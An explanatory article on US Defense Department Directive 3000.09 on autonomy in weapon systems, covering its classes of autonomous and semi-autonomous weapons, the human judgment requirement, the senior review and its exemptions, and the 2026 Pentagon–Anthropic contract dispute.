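# US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems

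## What the directive is and how it classifies weapons

Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's internal policy on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. The department issued it on 21 November 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the President gave the department 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year. The 90 days ended in early September, but in early December 2026 the 2023 text was still the latest available to the public.

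Directive 3000.09 is an instruction from the department's leaders to the rest of the department. It is neither a statute nor a treaty, so the department can change it without the consent of Congress or other countries. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

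The directive binds the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons for policing or border control. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026) that the directive governs how the department develops and fields these weapons, while separate guidance tied to the law of war governs the decision to use them.

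The department began work on the policy in the spring of 2011, when it convened a group of officers and civilian officials, according to Mark Gubrud, a critic of autonomous weapons, in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *US killer robot policy* (2013). Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted the text, and Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed it. Horowitz, writing in War on the Rocks, called it the world's first policy on autonomous weapon systems. The original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), was set to expire on 21 November 2022. A department spokesman told Gubrud that a ten-year limit was routine for such documents.

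The stated aim has stayed much the same since then. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) states it as to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Failures include coding errors and malfunctions, as well as operator mistakes, enemy decoys and jammed radio links. The department wants to keep the risk at an acceptable level, not necessarily zero, while the weapon still does its job.

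### Scope

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, whether kinetic (bullets and blast) or non-kinetic (such as some forms of electronic attack). It applies to crewed and remotely operated armed vehicles, and to guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

The department excluded cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (by laser or wire, for instance), mines, and unexploded ordnance from the directive. Most of these exclusions are easy to understand, since an unguided shell does not select targets and a surveillance drone does not attack them. The exclusion of mines is less obvious, because a mine goes off without anyone choosing its victim and would be hard to keep out of the definition of an autonomous weapon if the department had not excluded it by name.

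### The three classes

An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has failed. It is a subset of autonomous weapon systems rather than a category between autonomy and human control, because it can fire without anyone's permission.

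A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator." An operator is by definition a person, so a program that approves another program's choices would not qualify as one.

Much of the public debate uses different terms from the directive, which does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". The Congressional Research Service matches semi-autonomous weapons to "human in the loop", supervised autonomous weapons to "human on the loop" and other autonomous weapons to "human out of the loop". A weapon's class matters in practice because most autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, need approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding.

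The classification depends on who selects the target, not on how advanced the software is, so a weapon can be autonomous without anything that people would now call AI. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships, has a mode in which a fixed algorithm finds and shoots incoming missiles. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have deployed systems of this general kind since the early 1980s. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives another example, Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radars by itself and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition. A weapon can also use sophisticated software without being autonomous. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, drones that attacked Russian airfields could adjust their flight after losing radio contact and identify targets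 by computer vision, but operators had chosen the final target groups on their screens.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon uses the term "specific target group", which means a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks, or flotilla. A general class of targets does not count, and neither does a type, such as one model of tank. The 2012 text used the term without defining it. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, considers the definition of this term the most significant clarification in the 2023 text, because it settles how much autonomy a weapon can have and still count as semi-autonomous.

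### Hard cases

When an operator fires a homing missile at a chosen ship, nobody controls the missile after launch. At some distance from the target, it switches on a seeker, finds a ship and steers into it. The department classes such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics and procedures maximize the probability that the only targets in the seeker's view when it switches on are the ones the operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile, and on a probability. Lipton (2023), in the *New York Times*, put the Harpoon anti-ship missile among these weapons of "limited autonomy" and quoted Scharre's comparison with a police attack dog, whose handler chooses the suspect but cannot take the dog's place once it is running.

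The same loitering munition can be semi-autonomous on one mission and autonomous on another, with no change to its hardware or software. A loitering munition is a drone that flies over an area until it finds something to attack and then dives into it. If an operator sends one after a particular tank formation that scouts have located, it is working as a semi-autonomous weapon, because the formation is a specific target group. If the operator sends it to the same place to destroy any tank of a given model, it is autonomous, because a model of tank is a type of target and no operator has selected the tank that gets hit. Horowitz describes a weapon of this second kind, which uses an image classifier to look for Russian tanks, passes over everything else, and strikes when it finds one.

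The ship's defensive gun in automatic mode is also autonomous, even if its range is short and its program is simple. A sailor activates the mode, but the gun then selects the individual missiles. If the crew can halt it in time, it belongs to the operator-supervised subset, where Horowitz (2016) places many variants of these close-in weapon systems.

A weapon, such as a drone, that can operate in either semi-autonomous or autonomous mode counts as autonomous for purposes of review, because the 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Scharre names the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defense system as weapons with several modes of varying autonomy.

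A drone that can attack unaided, but whose users have decided that it never will, might meet the definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that is *intended* to engage only what an operator selected. Tan's example is the Altius, made by the US company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must approve each attack. The flow chart in the 2023 text classifies such a drone by its intended use, through the question of whether it is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". If it is, commanders may not use or modify it as an autonomous weapon without the approval that an autonomous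 weapon needs.

Outsiders therefore often cannot tell a weapon's class by examining it. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes that.

### The loophole objection

Gubrud has argued since 2013 that the semi-autonomous class permits much of what worries people about autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and home in. The operator must still select the targets, but the department did not specify what selecting involves. In his ICRAC article, Gubrud asked whether a spoken OK or a gesture would be enough. A machine that does everything else and needs only a signal to proceed would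 require a trivial modification, "perhaps a hack", to proceed without one.

Gubrud (2015), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, developed the point with the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was then entering production. In a video from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, the missile reroutes around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, picks out one ship among several and plans its final approach, all without contact with a human decision-maker. The Pentagon classed the missile as semi-autonomous. Yet it cannot check its target against the ship its operator had in mind. Its computers compare radar waveforms and infrared images with a database to produce a score, and it attacks if the score passes a threshold. The threshold must be below certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. Gubrud considers this a lethal decision made by a machine, whatever a person decided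 earlier.

The defense rests on a proviso in the definition that a weapon may automate all those functions only if operator control "is retained over the decision to select individual targets and specific target groups". In an exchange with Gubrud, Scharre and Horowitz wanted to focus on the human's decision and avoid using the word "decision" for anything the weapon does. They also pointed to a Nazi-era German torpedo that homed on the noise of a ship's propeller. If homing makes a weapon autonomous, then autonomous weapons have existed for generations and the alarm looks misplaced. A contributor to the online forum Just Security raised a related difficulty, that some proposed minimum standards of human control assume far more control than people have over the homing munitions every major military already uses.

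Gubrud accepts that consequence. He would call any weapon autonomous if it operates without further human intervention, and then list the existing kinds that a treaty should tolerate. He is concerned about the weapons that will follow existing ones such as the torpedo.

Part of his objection to the 2012 text no longer applies. He asked whether an operator could select a target by type, and the definition of a specific target group, added in 2023, rules that out. The definition also settles a question he raised in 2013 about how to classify the weapons from two canceled missile programs of the 2000s. They would have roamed an area searching for generic targets such as tanks and rocket launchers, so they would count as autonomous.

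A weapon is semi-autonomous if a machine finds and ranks the targets and a person only confirms them. The definition sets no minimum for what that person must know or how long they must think. The 2023 wording may have made the operator's role less clear. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. The 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement, and a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets by itself. Presumably the words "for engagement" still leave the commitment to attack with the operator, but "determination" made this clearer.

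### Proposals for new definitions in 2026

The President's order reopened the question of definitions. Tan argues in Just Security that they need tightening but not a wholesale rewrite, and he asks the department to specify how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined. In his example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The 2023 text does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Allowing this would bring the operator's choice close to "any tank in this area", which the text does not count as a selection, but if it is forbidden, the enemy can defeat a semi-autonomous attack by dispersing. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be held accountable for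 an unlawful strike.

Tan also worries about software that is not itself a munition. Scale AI, a US company, promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan does not see where such agents fit in the existing classes.

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the department treat the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. An autonomous weapon system would then be any agent, whether inside a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets once activated without further human intervention. They argue that the existing definition is already based on function. A program that merges sensor data, assigns targets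 and decides when to strike is selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense, so applying the definition only to the drone leaves out the software that makes the decision. They point to Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions and a battlefield management system called Delta connects drones, satellites and other sensors.

The argument from function is a good one, and the 2023 text does not clearly resolve it. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but its glossary only refers the reader to the department's general dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". However, it is unclear how far the CSIS proposal would reach. Its definition covers software that acts without further human intervention, yet Bondar and Mande also say the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include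 tools that only recommend targets to a person. Horowitz distinguishes these decision-support tools from autonomous weapons, although he worries about the tools more. He told Schneider that the danger is senior leaders trusting a dashboard's recommendations too much, and a rule about which machine may select a target does little to prevent that.

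## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, and why it is not a ban

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over ..." This does not mean that a person must approve every attack, although many people, including some senior officers, have read it that way. If it did, the department's own policy would prohibit autonomous weapons.

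The clause requires engineers to design a weapon so that people can exercise judgment over how it uses force. Whether people do so in a particular battle depends on other parts of the directive that cover training and use.

The clause names commanders as well as operators, so the judgment need not come from the person at the console or at the moment of firing. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition over a valley for half an hour, knowing what it will attack and who else is likely to be there. The commander has exercised judgment over the use of force even if nobody sees the target before the munition hits it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise describes the clause as calling for broad human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed."

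### Judgment and control

The fullest official explanation of the clause is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a white paper that the US government submitted in August 2018 to a group of governmental experts discussing lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva under a United Nations convention. The paper discusses the 2012 text, but the clause is almost word for word the same in the 2023 text.

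The white paper distinguishes judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator can control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" by reflexively pressing a button whenever it recommends a strike. Automation can also improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which gives the operator more time to understand the wider situation. A machine can even serve human intentions by taking control away. The white paper's example is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to fly into the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. This is an easy case, because practically every pilot wants to avoid crashing, while a commander's intentions for an attack are much harder to write down in advance.

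The human judgment clause can be stricter than a rule requiring a human in the loop. A person who reflexively presses a button to approve each target would satisfy such a rule, but arguably not the clause.

The white paper states that the "appropriate" level of human judgment is not fixed or "one-size-fits-all". It can differ between weapons, domains of warfare, operational contexts and even functions of the same weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. For example, the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot systems can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The US government expected such cases to become more common as engineers improved autonomous functions, so the appropriate level of human involvement can fall over time without any change to the clause.

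The white paper also describes how people can make the necessary judgments before an attack begins. A commander might confine a weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, which would make its use resemble artillery fire on the same area. Or engineers might give the weapon sensors that respond only to a signature civilian objects do not generally have, such as the emissions of an enemy radar. In either case, the weapon does not have to determine whether the target is lawful, because the commander has already done so and remains responsible for the result. Both methods depend on a target whose military character is stable and easy to specify. They would help much less with a weapon used to find individual fighters in a town, where a person who was a lawful target an hour ago may now be surrendering.

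### The duties that give the clause content

Paragraph 1.2 of the 2023 text also sets more concrete duties alongside the clause. The department has to test a weapon's hardware and software until there is "sufficient confidence" that it will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." A trial against tanks parked on a range would not be enough if a real enemy would use decoys, jam the sensors or change its behavior after the first attack. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behavior, which nobody programmed and which appears only when a system's parts interact with each other and their surroundings. If engineers later change the software, testers have to check that the change has not degraded critical safety features.

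A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. For example, a munition sent to search one stretch of road for 20 minutes may not continue to the next village after that without further input. If jamming has cut its radio link, it cannot receive that input and must stop.

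In the white paper, the United States justified the time limit on the grounds that an attack on a target a commander authorized can still count as unintended if the facts change before the weapon strikes, for example because the two sides have agreed to a ceasefire. This duty is the closest the directive comes to limiting how long before the strike a person may exercise judgment. However, the directive measures compliance against the commander's own intention and sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometers. A weapon can therefore comply even if the commander intends it to search a wide area for a long time.

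The interface has to be readily understandable to trained operators. It should show them which actions they need to take and which the system will take, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. This concern comes from past accidents with automated systems, including cases in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. According to the white paper, studies of such accidents found that failures often resulted from operator error, which better training and adherence to procedure could have prevented.

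The 2023 text also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. This standard is hard for machine learning systems to meet. In 2018, the US government acknowledged that AI systems often worked in ways that were opaque to their operators, and pointed to military research on explainable AI as a possible remedy.

The directive also requires anyone who authorizes, directs or carries out the use of these weapons to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, must use a weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval, so they may not use it for a wider purpose than the department approved.

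These requirements are substantial enough that a weapon could fail several of them, but a weapon could meet them all without anyone choosing or approving its individual targets.

### The ban reading

The belief that the directive bans autonomous weapons rests on a simple argument:

1. A weapon must allow appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.
2. Appropriate human judgment means that a person picks each target.
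3. An autonomous weapon picks targets without a person.
4. Therefore the directive forbids autonomous weapons.

The argument that the directive bans autonomous weapons fails because it wrongly assumes that a person must pick each target. Nothing in the directive supports that assumption, and much of the directive would make no sense if it were true. The argument's other premises, the rule about human judgment and the definition of an autonomous weapon, do come from the directive, and the conclusion would follow if all the premises were true.

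The clause applies by name to autonomous weapons. If it required a person to choose each target, no autonomous weapon could comply, and the department would have had no reason to define these weapons, write design rules for them and name the officials who may approve them. The department also exempts some autonomous weapons from those officials' approval, such as supervised guns that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The white paper states that the human judgment clause reflects "a deliberate decision to permit" weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting.

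Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. It requires anyone who wants to develop such a weapon to pass a very demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption. The Congressional Research Service also states that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports."

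Officials can approve weapons under the directive as written. If the review is so demanding that it amounts to a ban in practice, that is because of how officials use their power to approve weapons, and they could change that without changing the directive.

### Who has misread the directive

Allen found the misreading inside the military as well as in the press. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. Allen replied that he was "simply wrong." The mistake is more striking because of Pelini's job, since the department specifically exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they are used to defend bases and vehicles against drones.

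Allen's other military example is less clear-cut. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a person had to be in the decision-making process for lethal effects against another human. He thought this was "well within our current policies." Taken literally, that is compatible with the directive, because a general may set himself a stricter rule than the department does. The news outlet Breaking Defense, reporting his remarks, wrongly described the requirement as official department policy.

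The confusion continued into June 2026, when an unnamed defense official gave the news site NOTUS a statement about the President's order to update the directive. The official said that, under the directive, the military has always kept a human operator "in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The statement may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which would be roughly right. But most people understand "in the loop" to mean that a person chooses each target, and an autonomous weapon by definition does not need this. Two months earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) had warned that the requirement for human judgment does not mean these weapons operate with a human in the loop. Officials who use the phrase loosely assure the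 public of something the directive does not guarantee.

### The Anthropic dispute

The difference between a ban and conditional permission became important in early 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude AI models. In July 2025 the department had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

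On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that ruled out such terms. In it the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has also been known since September 2025, called for AI models free of usage restrictions "that may limit lawful military applications." Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day the President told federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk.

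Amodei said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones. He argued that using them this way would put troops and civilians at risk (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in the same report that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or conducting mass domestic surveillance. He said it wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes, and that Anthropic's agreement to this would keep the company from jeopardizing critical military operations. This position reflected a worry about who would be in charge. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Anthropic had asked how the department was using Claude, and that officials feared the company might try to limit uses it disliked. Attorney General Todd Blanche later wrote that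 operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The directive does not forbid the use that Anthropic refused to allow, so "any lawful use" would cover autonomous weapons. If the directive had banned them, Anthropic's restriction would have been largely redundant.

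The directive would also have applied to any autonomous weapon built around Claude, whatever the contract allowed. The department would have had to test the weapon against a realistic enemy, and a model as unreliable as Amodei described should have failed. The disagreement was therefore more about whether a supplier has to trust the department's testing process than about whether an unreliable weapon should be fielded. The directive doesn't settle that question, because it governs the department and doesn't cover what a company may refuse to sell.

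Anthropic had some reason not to treat the directive as a permanent safeguard, since the department can rewrite it. Hegseth's January memo also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, and listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should eliminate obstacles. The directive's testing rules are non-statutory, but the memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, and it is unclear whether the board could waive them.

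Parnell's assurance about autonomous weapons is hard to reconcile with the directive's definitions. The department already fields Phalanx and Patriot, which have autonomous modes, so he presumably meant newer weapons that travel out to search for targets. His assurance was also not a legal limit. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the department was using Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. Journalists have described different wartime uses. NOTUS, for example, cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. The directive may not cover this kind of software.

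In late August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case, upholding its exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on procurement security. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The department was already preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's products by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

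The litigation concerns retaliation, due process and the Secretary's powers over procurement. A final ruling for either side would probably not settle how much human judgment a weapon requires.

### The vagueness objection

Critics of autonomous weapons object that the human judgment clause forbids too little. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the 2023 text together. They welcomed its recognition of human judgment but objected that neither it nor the earlier version makes clear what level is "appropriate" or who decides. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, also notes the lack of a clear definition, which senators have since tried to supply in a bill.

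The two groups prefer a rule requiring "meaningful human control". They argue that control includes both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. They want governments to prohibit both weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control and all autonomous weapons that target people. The directive contains neither prohibition. It also states that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets", whereas Human Rights Watch thinks never engaging may be the right answer for the weapons it wants to prohibit.

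The idea of judgment leaves out the physical side of control. An operator may judge correctly that an attack has become a mistake and have no means of stopping it. The directive's rules on ending engagements and deactivating functions only partly fill this gap. But "meaningful human control" is not obviously more precise than "appropriate human judgment." The United States complained in 2018 that countries interpreted "human control" differently, and "meaningful" is open to interpretation in the same way as "appropriate." A defense official gave campaigners a similar reason for dropping "control" from part of the 2023 text, saying the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment.

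The main defense of the vague wording is that no single level of human judgment could suit every weapon. A rule strict enough for a munition that seeks out and attacks vehicles on a road used by civilians would keep a ship's gun from firing in the seconds it has to stop a missile. According to the white paper, technology also changes so fast that detailed standards might soon be obsolete.

This is a good argument against setting one fixed level of judgment, but not against setting several. The department already treats weapons differently according to what they attack and whether someone is supervising them. It could set minimum levels of judgment on the same basis, such as requiring more for a weapon that targets people than for one that shoots down missiles. It could also state in the directive that reflexive approval of a machine's recommendations is not enough. The US government came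 close to saying so in the white paper, but a paper submitted to a diplomatic meeting does not bind a program manager as the directive does.

The vagueness of "appropriate" probably matters most for semi-autonomous weapons. For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must determine that the level of human judgment is appropriate, so they at least decide what the word means case by case. Semi-autonomous weapons do not go through that review, so the service that buys one largely decides whether an operator who approves a new target every few seconds is exercising enough judgment.

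## How the senior review works and what is known of its use

Under the 2023 version of the directive, three officials conduct the senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the development decision and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the fielding decision. All three must agree, and the department's ordinary rules for buying weapons still apply.

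Formal development starts fairly late in a weapon program. For the largest programs, it starts at "Milestone B", when work moves from maturing the technology to engineering a product. For smaller ones, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the technology phase. Engineers can therefore build and test an experimental autonomous weapon without the three officials' approval. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover this science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). At that time, even the most advanced programs, such as the Navy's Sea Hunter drone ship, were still experimental.

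Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. The definition explicitly includes prototypes and applies however the department acquires the weapon, so a service cannot avoid the second review by labeling a weapon a prototype before sending it to a war zone.

A service that wants approval applies to the office of the Under Secretary for Policy. An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the approvers. Its members come from the approvers' offices, the Joint Staff, and the offices of the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, and the director of operational testing. On request, the group also advises a service on whether a weapon needs the review and what problems are likely to come up. Scharre points out that the group makes no decisions.

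### The four exemptions

Some weapons do not need the senior review, because of how the department intends to use them:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms, such as ships, against materiel targets. The attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack, in which the enemy fires too many weapons at once for people to handle them individually.
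3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, for example by jamming a drone's electronics. These do not need a supervisor.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the broadest of those that allow lethal force without an operator choosing the target. Scharre notes that it does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work." He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to defend itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight the tanks, and the cannon would not have needed a senior official's approval. Because tanks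 usually have people inside, limiting a weapon to materiel targets does not prevent it from killing people.

The supervision requirement narrows this gap, because an operator must be able to stop the robot dog before it does unacceptable damage. But the department did not define "defending", and almost any shot fired by a vehicle deep in enemy territory could count as defending.

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the human judgment clause still applies to them. Officials must also record the decision that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to check in the acquisition process, so that nobody forgets to ask whether a weapon needs the review. Human Rights Watch wanted more clarity about which person or agency decides this. On this point, the 2023 text requires only that the department's acquisition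 guidance call for a record.

### A worked example

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition that searches 20 square kilometers for up to 30 minutes and dives into any vehicle that its image classifier identifies as a particular model of armored personnel carrier. An operator can call off an attack by radio.

The flow chart in the 2023 text has four questions, and a yes to any of them sends the weapon to the ordinary acquisition process:

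- Does an earlier approval cover the weapon, or is it only intended for semi-autonomous use? No. The munition is new, and a model of vehicle is not a specific target group.
- Is it a supervised weapon that defends crewed platforms or staffed installations from time-critical or saturation attacks by materiel targets? No. It has a supervisor and attacks equipment, but it goes out to hunt.
- Is it a supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets? No, for the same reason.
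- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? No. It explodes.

The munition therefore needs the senior review. Before formal development, the approvers must verify seven things, most of which concern the design and the plans for testing it:

1. The design allows appropriate human judgment in the way the Army expects to plan and carry out attacks. The Army might show that an officer sets the search area and launch time after seeing the latest reports of who is there.
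2. The munition is designed to keep to the time and area its users intend, so this one must end its search after 30 minutes even without a radio link.
3. The design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Some armies build ambulances on the same hulls as personnel carriers, so the Army would have to explain how the munition avoids them.
4. Safety features, cybersecurity and protection against tampering minimize the probability and consequences of failures.
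5. Plans exist for realistic testing, to a standard that matches the harm an unintended engagement could do.
6. Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI and its responsible AI strategy, because the classifier uses AI.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review in coordination with the general counsel.

If the three officials approve, the Army may develop the munition but not yet field it. The review before fielding also has seven criteria, and now the Army must produce results:

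1. The Army has demonstrated that the munition, its interface and its training and procedures let people exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war.
2. The safety and security features are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes that could cause failures. If enemy crews start welding metal cages onto their vehicles, somebody has to notice that the classifier is getting worse.
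3. Tests have assessed the munition under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.
4. Commanders and operators have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand the limits of the munition's autonomy.
5. The interface meets the directive's requirements for trained operators.
6. The Army's use of the AI will be consistent with the ethical principles and the strategy.
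7. Lawyers have completed the full legal review.

Limiting the risk to non-targets would probably be the hardest criterion to meet. Israel's Harpy largely avoids the problem by homing on enemy radar signals. An image classifier has to tell vehicles apart by their appearance, but the enemy can change how its vehicles look, and an ambulance may look like a target.

Neither list of criteria includes a number, and the directive sets no numerical limit on how often the munition may mistake an ambulance for a personnel carrier and still pass. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help determine how safe a weapon must be. Until a threshold exists for this kind of weapon, the approvers must decide what error rate is acceptable.

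Evidence from other AI projects gives some reason to doubt that the Army would be well prepared for the AI criteria. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The department's responsible AI division had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions as of February. The survey sample was small and included early-stage projects and tools that are not weapons. These findings do not show that a bad weapon has passed the senior review.

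### When a modified weapon needs a new review

The approval covers the munition that the officials reviewed. A later version needs a new review before development and another before fielding if changes in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what they approved. For example, if the officials approved the munition for use against one kind of vehicle in open desert, a version that attacks several kinds of vehicle in towns would almost certainly need a new review.

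An older weapon that was never autonomous also needs the review if engineers add an autonomous mode, unless its intended use is exempt.

Machine learning makes this rule harder to apply, because engineers may retrain a classifier every time the enemy changes how its vehicles look. Before the 2023 revision, Allen warned in his CSIS article that a full review for every retraining could become an "insurmountable" barrier. He proposed that the approvers assess the process for collecting new training data and testing updates, and state in advance which new features would trigger another review. The 2023 text doesn't describe such an arrangement, but its threshold of a substantial difference allows for one. Retraining the classifier on new photographs of the same personnel carrier could reasonably fall within the original approval, though the Army would still have to test the update.

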